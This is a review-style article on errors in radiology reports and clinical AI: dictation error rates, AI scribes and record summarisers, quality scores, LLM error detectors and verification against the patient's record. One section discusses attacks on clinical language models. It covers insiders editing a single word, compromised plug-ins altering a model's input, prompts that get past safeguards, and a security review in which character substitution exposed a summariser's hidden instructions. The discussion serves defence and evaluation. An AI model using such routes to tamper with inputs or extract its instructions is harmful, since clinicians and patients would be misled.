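*Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015) describes an audit of dictated reports from January 2011 to April 2014 at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Thirteen medical transcriptionists proofread 213,977 reports that 147 radiologists had corrected and signed themselves. They found errors in 9.7% of the reports and "material" errors in 1.9%. The odds of an error were 3.7 times as high in reports on cross-sectional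 scans, such as CT, as in reports on plain X-rays, possibly because cross-sectional reports are longer.

The 1.9% is hard to interpret because the paper defines "material" in two ways. The abstract describes errors that the transcriptionists believed would alter the interpretation of the report. The methods section instead counts an error as material if the transcriptionist could not readily work out what the radiologist meant. A swapped side changes the interpretation but leaves the sentence clear, so a proofreader would miss it unless another sentence gave the other side. The audit therefore probably missed many of the errors that most resemble the experimental edits.

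*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* provides the newest large count of report errors. Two senior radiologists labelled 95,582 Chinese reports from March to May 2025 and confirmed at least one error in 4.6% of them, although senior colleagues had already routinely reviewed the reports. The figure includes impressions that left out or contradicted a finding, so it is not an error rate for speech recognition. The researchers did not grade the errors' severity. The reviewers also had no images, so they would have missed a wrong side that appeared consistently throughout a report.

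In *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) examined 571,264 finalised reports from a hospital in Wuhan and found that 4.19% contained an error, usually a spelling mistake. Wrong sides appeared in 0.06% of reports and wrong units in 0.02%. At these rates, a department that issues 500 reports a day would send out one with the wrong side about every three days.

However, two radiologists checked 1,000 of these reports by hand and found 506 errors, including 35 wrong sides and 40 wrong units. At the overall rates, we would expect fewer than one of each. Pan and colleagues describe the sample as random, but perhaps it contained far more errors than usual. Their software, which seems to have produced the overall rates, caught 77% of the wrong sides in the sample, so the errors it missed can't explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Until someone explains the gap, 0.06% is a weak estimate of how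 often reports name the wrong side.

### The words that go wrong

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model searched 800 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou for errors, and radiologists confirmed 117 of those it flagged. The reports are described as verified in the abstract but unverified in the methods section, so it is unclear whether the errors had already passed a senior reviewer. The paper also includes real examples from the hospital's reports, including the wrong side of the body and the wrong unit of measurement.

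O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested eight current transcription systems in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*. The systems transcribed recordings of one speaker reading 100 published surgical case reports, which averaged 329 words. Depending on the system, 30% to 68% of the transcripts contained at least one error that was not obvious to a reader and could affect the patient's care. Dragon Medical One, a dictation product trained on medical vocabulary, was one of the two systems at 68%.

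The table shows errors from both studies.

| Kind of word | Correct text | Text with the error | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | left fifth finger | right fifth finger | Shen and colleagues |
| Unit | 1.2 cm | 1.2 mm | Shen and colleagues |
| Severity | fracture with displaced fragments | nondisplaced fracture | Shen and colleagues |
| Negation | nodal metastasis | no metastases | O'Kane and colleagues |
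| Number | creatinine 0.57 | creatinine 9.57 | O'Kane and colleagues |
| Disease | hypothyroidism | hyperthyroidism | O'Kane and colleagues |

Most of these errors resemble the term swaps of Paschali and colleagues. In the negation error, the software transcribed "nodal" incorrectly, which changed the report from saying the cancer had spread to saying it had not.

Unlike the experimental swaps, the radiology errors in the table were all wrong impressions in reports with correct findings, so anyone who read both sections could see the conflict. A model given only the impression to rewrite for the patient would have no findings to check it against. Errors that agree with the rest of the report may be just as common, but searching the text alone can't find them.

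The rates measured by O'Kane and colleagues do not apply to signed radiology reports, because their transcripts were long, uncorrected and about surgery. But their recordings had a single speaker in a controlled setting, which is easier to transcribe than dictation in a busy reading room.

The researchers also had GPT-5 correct the transcripts from one system, which reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 53% to 30%. It fixed 51 of the 89 clinically significant errors, left 38 and added four. It did best where the context revealed the mistake, as when the transcript named an antifungal drug as the treatment for a bacterial infection. It left "6%" where the speaker had said "60%", because nothing else in the text determined the number. In one of the new errors, it replaced "malformation" with "malignant". Correcting a transcript therefore carries the same risk of adding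 errors as cleaning a noisy question before a model answers it.

### From the transcript to the generated note

Speech-recognition errors matter more when another model writes from the transcript. *Beyond WER* (2026) gives the example of a patient who says "I don't see that larger circular rash". If background noise makes the software drop "don't", the generated note records a rash the patient denied having. The study pairs clean and noisy recordings of the same conversation, so researchers can trace the false finding to the lost word.

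Most transcript errors do not reach the clinical note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested four commercial AI scribes on simulated clinic visits. Their transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per case, and 19.5% of the errors passed into the note, which is two or three per visit. The count includes trivial errors, and the study gives no separate rate for errors involving negation or left and right. An AI scribe can easily drop a garbled phrase, but a fluent sentence that is missing its "not" looks like any other statement by the patient.

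### How much correction removes

Clinicians catch most transcription errors. In notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016, 63.6% of raw transcripts had a clinically significant error, compared with 7.8% of signed versions, according to AuntMinnie's *Manual review required with speech recognition software*, a radiology news report. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2019) reports errors of any kind in 96.3% of first transcripts of dictated notes and 42.4% of finalised notes. Studies of radiology alone found errors in anywhere from 22% to nearly 50% of reports, according to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review. Much of the variation probably comes from what each study counted.

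These figures come from clinicians correcting their own words, often after a professional transcriptionist had already corrected them. A reader of an AI summary of a long record did not write the text and may never have seen the notes behind it.

### A record summariser in daily use

Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina use a platform called Scout to search and summarise patient records, including imaging notes. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed its logs from September 2025 to early August 2026, when 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records. About 40% of the tasks involved summary or synthesis, and another 16% involved drafting or rewriting text. After Duke opened the platform to 8,306 staff accounts in July 2026, 1,768 people used it for the first time within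 29 days.

Scout's developers report two defects. A rare retrieval failure could cause Scout to write an answer without supporting evidence. In discharge summaries, the model sometimes misread drug doses described in words and added them up wrongly, a mistake that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot. Clinicians found this problem before the task went into use, and no wrong dose entered a patient's chart. The developers then instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses.

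Copying also preserves any errors already in the notes, and Scout's main safeguard, a link from every claim to its source, can't catch them. If a radiologist's report gives the wrong side of the body, a clinician who follows the link will find the same error in the source.

Duke requires clinicians to validate what Scout writes, but the study does not report how many citations users opened or how much text they changed, so it is unclear how often they check. Users surveyed in May 2026 reported saving 5 to 15 minutes of chart review per patient. Some of that time must be saved by reading less of the original record, where a clinician might notice that two notes disagree. Yeh and colleagues also say they lacked a complete series of incidents, so the count of two defects is a minimum.

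### AI-written impressions

Companies also sell software that drafts the impression from the findings. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions*, evaluated Rad AI's product on 200 CT reports from a cancer centre in Florida. Ten clinicians rated three impressions for each scan without knowing their origin: the radiologist's own, one from Rad AI's model and one from GPT-4.1. The radiologists who had written the reports scored all three almost equally for correctness, between 2.85 and 2.88 out of 3. Average ratings for the likelihood of harm were between 1.01 and 1.14, where 1 was the lowest possible.

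Rad AI paid for the research and its publication. Several of the researchers, including both who conceived the study, are or were its employees and may own shares in it. According to the paper, the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, but current or former employees did much of the statistical analysis and wrote the first draft.

The low harm ratings are weak evidence even without these ties. The independent radiologists agreed with one another on correctness barely more than chance (0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With 200 reports, the study could easily miss an error that occurs once in several hundred. The researchers gave the models the findings as the radiologists had written them, so the ratings don't show what the models do when the findings contain a wrong word. Phadke and colleagues did not measure how often radiologists edit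 or accept the drafts in practice, which they leave to future work.

### Whether anyone has altered an input on purpose

There is no known published case of someone deliberately altering the input to a report generator or clinical summariser in routine use. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry, *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), on a special report about the subject in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The monitor lists it as a hazard because the report describes possible harm and no actual incident. The entry classifies only that report and is not a survey of hospitals.

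The Radiological Society of North America's *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* describes attacks on the model itself, through false material in its training data or prompts that get past its safeguards. It also describes attacks through the surrounding software, where an intruder could manipulate the results of image analysis or install programs. The report's example of a safer design is a model on the hospital's private cloud, behind a firewall, open only to authorised staff and monitored for unusual activity.

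This design keeps strangers out, but authorised staff write the reports and notes that the model reads. An employee who replaced "left" with "right" in a report would be using ordinary permissions, so monitoring for break-ins would not detect the change. The employee would not need any technical skill either. Hall (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risks with Large Language Models*, quotes the special report's lead author, Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, as warning that language models make attacks far easier for non-experts. Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, found that several common AI tools outside the hospital's own systems seldom refuse to alter fields in medical notes, though they tested sick-note templates, not clinical records.

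### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and to be as resilient as possible to errors in their operating environment. The article does not prescribe a particular test, and its requirements do not apply yet. They will cover a summariser only if the Act classes it as high-risk.

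Under NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, as O'Kane and colleagues describe it, a clinician should review the text for missing or incorrect information before it is used in the patient's care, and hospitals should keep auditing. A clinician who remembers the consultation can do this review well, but a colleague who reads the note a month later has only the text to go on.

Duke reviewed Scout's security in early 2026, before a wide release. Testers tried to extract other patients' data and to provoke harmful output. They found that an unusual substitution of characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than the developers intended. This was the closest the review came to testing a token edit, and the published description mentions no test with altered text in a patient's record. Duke assessed clinical correctness separately, task by task.

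### Why the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence

A deliberate one-word change to a report looks the same as an accidental one. A radiologist who noticed "right" where the scan showed the left would naturally assume a dictation error, and the department would correct the report without investigating further. Even a hospital that recorded every such error would need the document's edit history or the original audio to tell tampering from misheard dictation. Error-detection software doesn't help because it checks the wording, not who changed it.

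Clinicians would never see some changes to a model's input. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* points out that a compromised plug-in or retrieval system can alter this input without the user's knowledge. The patient's record would still be correct, and the error in the summary would look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

Cases have also had little time to accumulate. Most of Scout's users got access less than a month before the study ended, and few hospitals have published comparable logs.

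A better reason to expect few attacks of this kind is that anyone who can edit a patient's record can already mislead the doctors who read it, with or without a summariser. Accidental errors happen without anyone intending harm, and Mayo's transcriptionists found nearly 4,000 reports with material errors in a little over three years.

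## Tests of quality scores and error detectors

Radiologists do not have time to reread every report for wrong words, so researchers have developed software that looks for them. A quality score compares a generated report with a reference, usually a radiologist's report on the same scan. Developers use these scores to choose between models. An error detector flags statements that look wrong in a single report, so a hospital could run one before the radiologist signs.

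### A missing "no" in word-overlap scores

The oldest quality scores count shared words. ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. If the reference has n words, the generated text m words and the shared sequence L words, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

BLEU counts how many of the generated text's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference. Both scores are 1 for identical texts.

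Suppose that the reference is the invented sentence "There is a moderate left pleural effusion and no pneumothorax."

| Generated text | Clinically correct | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a moderate left pleural effusion and pneumothorax. | No | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| There is a moderate right pleural effusion and no pneumothorax. | No | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Moderate left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax. | Yes | 0.75 | 0.31 |
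| No pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion. | Yes | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Deleting "no" leaves nine of the ten words in order, so ROUGE-L is 18/19. In a 100-word report, the same deletion would give a score of 0.995. The two correct versions score much lower because they are terse or reverse the order. A developer who relied on these scores would prefer the model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax.

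BERTScore avoids part of this problem by comparing the vectors that a language model assigns to the words, so a synonym counts as nearly the same word. But "left" and "right" also have similar vectors, so swapping them may lower the score only slightly.

### Flipped negations in spine MRI reports

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on lumbar spine MRI reports. They edited reference reports by fixed rules and compared each edited report with its original. On their scale, an identical report scores 100 and a report of the same length with randomly drawn words scores 0. Some edits were harmless by design, such as replacing "small" with "minor" or adding a standard opening line. Others reversed negations or moved a finding to a different level of the spine.

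| Edit | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 6.6% (BERTScore), 14.2% (BLEU) |
| Added standard phrases and similar changes to the structure | 11.5% (BERTScore), 12.6% (BLEU) |
| Reversed negation | 6.6% |
| Wrong spinal level | 5.3% |
| Exchanged medical terms | 5.5% |

The last three figures appear to be for BERTScore. If so, reversing a negation lowered BERTScore exactly as much as replacing a few words with synonyms, and changing the structure lowered it most. The conclusion that the scores penalise style more than diagnostic errors therefore holds clearly for added phrases, but not for synonyms.

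The sorting of the edits is also doubtful in places. The paper counts swapping "disc herniation" and "disc bulge" as a change of meaning, but its supplement describes the same swap as harmless. The main text is right about this pair, since radiologists distinguish the two, but another pair in the group, "stenosis" and "narrowing", is close to synonymous. One of the added closing phrases makes a clinical claim, that there are no additional significant abnormalities. The comparison also doesn't control for how many words each edit changed. Reversing a few negations changes less text than adding an opening and closing line, which will affect any score that measures similarity.

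The scores of generated reports are stronger evidence of the problem. MAIRA-2, a model developed for chest X-rays, began one description of a spine MRI by reporting clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. Its average BERTScore on the same type of scan was 89.7, against 91.6 for the best model, MedGemma. When the researchers asked MedGemma and GPT-5 which spinal levels were affected, the models' balanced accuracy was between 50% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

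*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of the effect of style, used 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style and then added errors to the rewritten version. The researchers scored the faulty version once against the original report and once against the error-free rewrite, which had the same clinical content as the original. Six of the seven metrics rated the faulty report as better when the reference shared its style. The exception was a metric that used GPT-4 to count the lines that needed correction.

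### Scores that compare findings

Newer scores use a language model to break each report into findings and compare those. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, had GPT-5.2 list the abnormal findings in the reference and in the generated chest X-ray report, and give each a weight w for its clinical importance:

- 1 for an urgent finding
- 0.5 for one that needs action but is not urgent
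- 0.25 for one that needs no action but is worth recording
- 0 for a harmless finding that is normal for the patient's age

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may need action at 25.

A finding that appears in both reports earns credit, which shrinks if the generated report gets its details wrong. Each detail error that could change treatment, such as the wrong lung, adds 0.5 to a penalty e, and the credit is w · w/(w + e). If C is the total credit, F the total weight of invented findings and W the total weight of the reference findings, the score is

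S = (C − F) / W

When S is negative, the method replaces it with −A/(1 + A), where A = F − C, so the result never falls below −1. A perfect report scores 1, and a blank normal report scores 0 if the patient has any finding that counts.

In the made-up example sentence, the effusion has a weight of 0.5. Deleting "no" adds a false pneumothorax. If GPT-5.2 rates it as urgent, then C = 0.5 and F = 1, and the score is −0.33, lower than a blank normal report would get. Naming the wrong side halves the credit for the effusion and gives a score of 0.50. Both correct rewordings score 1, so they now rank above the two errors, provided that the model reads the sentences correctly.

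The formula deducts half the credit for an effusion reported on the wrong side but only a third for an urgent finding, although the error is at least as dangerous for the urgent finding. The method also ignores normal statements, so a report that wrongly states "no pneumothorax" scores the same as one that never mentions pneumothorax, even though the false statement would probably mislead a clinician more.

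Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, included normal statements. Their method also uses a language model, and it works in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The model lists every finding in each report, normal or abnormal, and rates it as critical, urgent, notable or routine. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor ordered the scan to look for an embolism.
2. **Matching.** The model pairs findings about the same thing, even if they contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form one pair.
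3. **Grading.** Fixed rules compare whether the finding is present and which side it is on. Rules and the model together compare sizes and changes over time, and the model alone grades details such as location, severity and certainty.

The main result is the number of significant errors, which are those rated notable or higher. When two findings contradict each other, the pair gets the higher of their two ratings, so a false denial is rated as seriously as the finding it denies. In the invented sentence, the missing "no" and the wrong side should each count as one significant error, and the rewordings should not count as errors of this kind.

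### How well the scores agree with radiologists

Researchers judge a score by how closely its ranking of reports matches radiologists' rankings. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of reports, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.79 means that about nine pairs in ten are in the same order. The table shows results from tests by Corbière and colleagues. The fourth column is for asking the same language model to count the significant errors in a single request instead of the three stages.

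| What the radiologists counted | RadMatch | CRIMSON | Single request | Radiologists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, chest X-ray | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Significant errors, chest and abdominal CT | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| All errors, chest and abdominal CT | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

RadMatch did better than CRIMSON in each row, but the single request did about as well as RadMatch or better. RadMatch's three stages are useful mainly because they produce a record that a person can check. Three radiologists checked 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 scans and confirmed 98.5% of the pairings and 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often with the ratings, downgrading 25 of 100 errors that RadMatch called significant.

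RadMatch's τ of 0.45 does not make it more reliable than a radiologist, because the radiologists' agreement on significant errors in CT reports was only 0.40. In that test, a language model had rewritten real reports and inserted errors that the researchers intended to be significant. The radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Paschali and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked their GPT-5 judge.

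Baharoon and colleagues reported higher agreement for CRIMSON (τ of 0.61 to 0.71) in their own tests on four sets of chest X-ray reports. An older score, GREEN, did about as well, at 0.62 to 0.70. In a separate test, CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 difficult cases and GREEN in ten. The researchers designed these cases around the features that set CRIMSON apart, such as ignoring normal statements, so the result is weak evidence of a general advantage.

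Scores that count findings should work better than the whole-document scores that barely changed when Liu and colleagues inserted a diagnosis into patients' records. But all these scores assume that the reference is correct. If a radiologist's report names the wrong side, a generated report that names the correct side loses points. There may be no reference for a new patient, which is why hospitals are interested in detectors.

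### Building errors to train and test detectors

Developers need many faulty reports with known errors, and real ones are laborious to collect. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReXErr*, had GPT-4o insert errors into chest X-ray reports. With three radiologists, they defined 12 error types in three groups:

- **Added content:** an invented finding, a false denial or a medical device that the patient doesn't have.
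- **Changed details:** a different severity, location or measurement, or the wrong name or position for a device.
- **Language errors:** typos, homophones, repetitions and contradictions.

Software picks one type from each group for every report. It can pick a changed detail only if the report contains a relevant word, so it does not select a changed measurement for a report that has none. It also favours details that few reports mention. Even so, only 6% of the training reports had a changed measurement, while 38% had a changed location.

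A clinician reviewed 100 of the altered reports and judged that a person or an AI system could plausibly have written 83 of them. GPT-4o did not always make a change throughout the report. In one example, the distance between a breathing tube and the point where the windpipe divides became 4.3 mm in the findings but stayed 4.3 cm in the impression. A detector trained on such reports could learn to look for contradictions between sections, and would then miss an error that both sections repeat. GPT-4o was also instructed to put an error in every sentence if possible, whereas real faulty reports usually contain only one error. Rao and colleagues did not train a detector.

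### Prompts that follow a radiologist's checks

The first detectors looked for specific mistakes, such as naming the wrong side of the body or describing a uterus in a male patient. By 2024, researchers were testing general language models. *Generative large language models for detection of speech recognition errors in radiology reports* (Schmidt, Seah and colleagues, 2024) applied them to dictation errors, and later studies have adopted its division of errors into clinically significant and other errors.

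Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, tested whether a better prompt would help. Their prompt leads the model through six checks:

1. Are the organs, sides and positions possible and consistent?
2. Do sizes and units agree throughout?
3. Do the sections, and the different image types they describe, agree with one another?
4. Does the impression match the findings, including qualifiers such as "possible"?
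5. Is anything missing that a report on this scan should contain?
6. Are the terms standard and unambiguous?

The test set had 1,200 reports from a Beijing hospital. Radiologists had found 1,170 errors in 900 of them during routine quality checks, and the other 300 had none. Seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the reports with the six checks and with a plain request to list any errors. The table gives average F1 scores.

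| Type of error | Plain prompt | Six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or unit | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Typographical | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Findings and impression disagree | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Missing or unsupported finding | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Wrong interpretation | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| All errors | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Some of the gain comes from asking the model to reason in steps. GPT-4o scored 0.88 with the plain prompt, 0.90 when told to think step by step and 0.93 with the six checks. The checks helped most with errors that require comparing statements, but increased the time per report by 68%. The results have no separate category for wrong-side errors, so it is unclear how much the first check helped with them.

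Models given plain prompts can do much worse. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) put one error into each of 1,024 copies of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of them and Llama 3.3 in 54%. Both models did worst on physically impossible statements that any radiologist would spot at once, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 detected these in 46% of CT reports and 34% of MRI reports.

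The test included no error-free reports, so even these rates may overstate how well the models detect errors. A model that flagged a third of all reports at random would detect a third of the errors. On a stricter test, which also required the model to identify the type of error correctly, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 48% of cases.

### Errors that radiologists really made

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, used mistakes from daily work at a hospital in Wenzhou. They began with 4,480 reports that were later corrected and kept 1,363, which contained 1,551 errors. The errors were omissions, additions, semantic errors, wrong locations and other types.

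DeepSeek-R1 was the best of eight models and found 89% of the errors in the main test set, including 96% of the wrong locations. In a smaller comparison with people, on 100 faulty and 100 error-free reports, it found 83% of the errors and had a false-positive rate of 3%. Radiologists found about 79% and had false-positive rates of 0% to 1%. DeepSeek-R1 was weakest on added statements, finding 53% of them, while the two radiologists who did best on this type found 89%.

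The 89% is probably too high. The researchers prepared the reference list of errors using models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest errors that the first radiologist had missed. A senior radiologist could reject the suggestions, but the final list is still biased towards errors that such models detect. The researchers also refined their prompt on 100 reports from the main test set.

The same prompt found 94% of the errors that the researchers had inserted into English reports and, in the smaller comparison, 83% of the real errors in Chinese reports. Inserted errors may be easier to find, though the reports also differ in other ways.

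Detectors look even better in the largest test. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that the model Qwen3 found 99% of the faulty reports in a set of 95,582, and that 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty. These results are surprisingly good, since the two radiologists who labelled the reports agreed with a kappa of only 0.78 before they resolved their differences. In an earlier round on 10,000 of the reports, Qwen3's accuracy was 0.96. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.95 if those reports had the same error rate as the full set. The paper does not explain the difference between the two rounds.

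### False alarms when errors are rare

Errors are far more common in most test sets than in a hospital's reports, so a detector that does well on a test set can still produce mostly false alarms in practice. Li and colleagues calculated this effect for a detector that finds 75% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 9% of correct ones.

Suppose that 2% of reports contain an error. Among 1,000 reports, the detector flags 15 of the 20 faulty ones and 88 of the 980 sound ones, so 15 of its 103 flags are correct. A department that issues 500 reports a day would get about 52 flags daily, of which seven or eight would point to a real error.

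In general, if p is the share of faulty reports, s the share of those that the detector finds and f the share of sound reports that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p))

The next table applies this formula with s = 0.75. The first column of results matches the calculation by Li and colleagues, and the other two assume that the detector wrongly flags fewer of the sound reports.

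| Faulty reports | 9% of sound reports flagged | 3% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% of flags right | 34% | 60% |
| 5% | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| 10% | 48% | 74% | 89% |
| 20% | 68% | 86% | 95% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct much more than finding a few more errors does. In the first row, raising s from 0.75 to 1 would increase that share only from 15% to 18%.

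The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure precisely on a small set of reports. Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 3% for DeepSeek-R1 on 100 error-free reports, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8%. In the large Chinese test, 90% of Qwen3's flags were correct, which by the formula implies that it flagged only about 0.5% of sound reports.

False alarms are a particular problem for the rarest errors. If 0.06% of reports name the wrong side, as Pan and colleagues estimated, 10,000 reports contain six such errors. A detector for this error alone that flagged 1% of the other reports would raise about 100 false alarms. Radiologists who receive that many may stop reading the alarms carefully.

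### Edits that leave nothing to find

A detector that reads only the report can find an error only if the text contains a sign of it. If the findings describe a left pleural effusion and the impression describes a right one, the sections disagree, and any of the better detectors should flag the error. If both sections say "right" when the fluid is on the left, the report is still consistent, fluent and medically possible, and it would pass all six of RadCoT's checks. Li and colleagues state that their method cannot check a diagnosis against the scan.

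The detection rates above describe only errors that are visible in the text. Zhou and colleagues excluded misdiagnoses, disputed reports and errors that could be verified only from the images, which removed about 70% of the corrected reports. The large Chinese study also counted only errors that a reader could identify from the report alone. Neither study shows what share of all the errors in a hospital's reports a detector would find.

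This limit may partly explain the results for changed locations in the study by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues. The researchers moved findings to the wrong place, for example from the right frontal lobe to the left, and GPT-4.1 detected the change in 82% of CT reports but only 49% of MRI reports. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because CT reports use more standard wording. The CT reports may also have named the side more than once, so that the changed word conflicted with another sentence. The published results do not show how often the original location remained elsewhere in the report.

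Software that drafts the impression from the findings could make errors that appear in both sections more common. When a radiologist dictates both, a slip in one usually conflicts with the other, and a detector can flag the conflict. A faithful AI draft repeats a slip in the findings, so the detector has no conflict to find.

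## Checking generated statements against the image or the record

Verification compares each generated statement with evidence outside the generated text, such as the scan, the patient's other notes or, for a summary, the source document. It can therefore catch some errors that leave no sign in the report itself. Whether it catches a token edit depends largely on whether the edit also altered that evidence.

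### Looking up each statement in the patient's notes

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, automated the way a clinician checks a text against a patient's chart. Their system works in three steps:

1. **Split.** A language model rewrites the text as short statements that each make one claim, such as "The patient has a history of COPD." It does the same to the notes in the patient's record and stores the results as facts, with the time and type of each note.
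2. **Retrieve.** For each statement, the software searches the stored facts for the most relevant ones, by meaning and by shared words. The best versions of the system retrieved 50 facts per statement.
3. **Judge.** The language model compares the statement with the retrieved facts, chooses a label and gives a reason. "Supported" means that the facts fully back the statement. "Not supported" means that they contradict it or back only part of it, and "not addressed" means that the record does not mention it.

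In one example, VeriFact checked 30 statements from an AI-written hospital course for a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. It labelled 27 as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One unsupported statement attributed the patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but the notes attributed it to a planned procedure. The other was that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The retrieved facts did not mention this, so by VeriFact's own definitions the label should have been "not addressed". VeriFact chose "not supported" over "not addressed" more often than clinicians did. Confusing the two matters because a statement that contradicts the notes needs correcting, but one they don't mention may be new information.

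Splitting a summary into separate statements can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests and then their joint result, from which the model produced a statement that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, something such a scan cannot show.

### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

The researchers tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the database that Liu and colleagues used for the overcall experiment. Each patient had two hospital courses, one written by a clinician and one by the language model Llama 3.1, which VeriFact also used to split texts and judge statements. The researchers divided every text both into whole sentences and into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements in the first version of the study and 13,070 in the final dataset. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released that dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, in August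 2026.

Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, and the majority label became the standard. Two more clinicians labelled the 478 statements on which all three disagreed, and discussed any remaining disputes with a third clinician. The first round took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

| Text | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final label |
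|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| AI-written | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written | Single claims | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Clinician-written | Sentences | 66.6% | 78.5% |

VeriFact's figures for clinician-written text combine "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label. This raised its agreement by 10 to 15 points, so the figures are not comparable with the clinicians' figures beside them. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives a best result of 93.2% for the final version of the study.

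Chung and colleagues compare 92.7% with 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the first figure is for sentences and the second for single claims. The figures also measure different things, since VeriFact is compared with the clinicians' majority and the clinicians with each other. When one of three clinicians dissents, two of the three pairs disagree but only one clinician disagrees with the majority, so a clinician disagrees with the majority about half as often as with a colleague. This implies that a single clinician matched the majority about 94% of the time on claims and 92% on sentences. VeriFact matched it 89% of the time on claims and 93% on sentences, which is worse than a clinician on claims and about equal on sentences. The calculation slightly overstates the clinicians' performance, since each one's own vote counts towards the majority.

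Overall agreement also depends mostly on easy cases, because most statements in the AI-written summaries were correct. A program that approved every statement would also have scored well. On the statements that matter most for safety, those that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement among the clinicians was only 31% to 34%. It is partly lower because selecting statements this way favours disputed ones. Even so, the disagreement leaves no firm standard for measuring how many false statements VeriFact catches.

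### When the error is in the record

VeriFact treats the record as the truth. In the invented impression from the first section, an edit changed "small left pleural effusion" to "small right pleural effusion". If an earlier X-ray report or a nurse's note places the fluid on the left, the search should bring up the conflicting facts, and the judge can flag the summary. If only the edited report mentions the fluid, every retrieved fact agrees with the mistake. An error that a clinician has since corrected can also reappear, because the old note stays in the record. Retrieving more facts improved VeriFact's agreement with clinicians, and the improvement had not levelled off at 50 facts, which suggests a wider search may find more of these conflicts.

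An unsupported diagnosis is harder to catch. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the inserted "possible" diagnosis was part of the patient's record, so a summary that repeated it with the same hedge would pass a check against that record.

A second mention of a diagnosis is reassuring only if someone reached it independently, and AI tools may make that less common. Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into patients' records. When these made up a quarter of a record, the main model's hospital courses contained about four more claims than when the inserted text was copied from human notes. The share of claims that matched the clinician's own hospital course was 3.7 percentage points lower. The share that contradicted it barely changed, so most of the extra claims were additions that may have been true. But each inserted summary also repeats statements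 from earlier notes, so an error in one note could look like the shared view of several.

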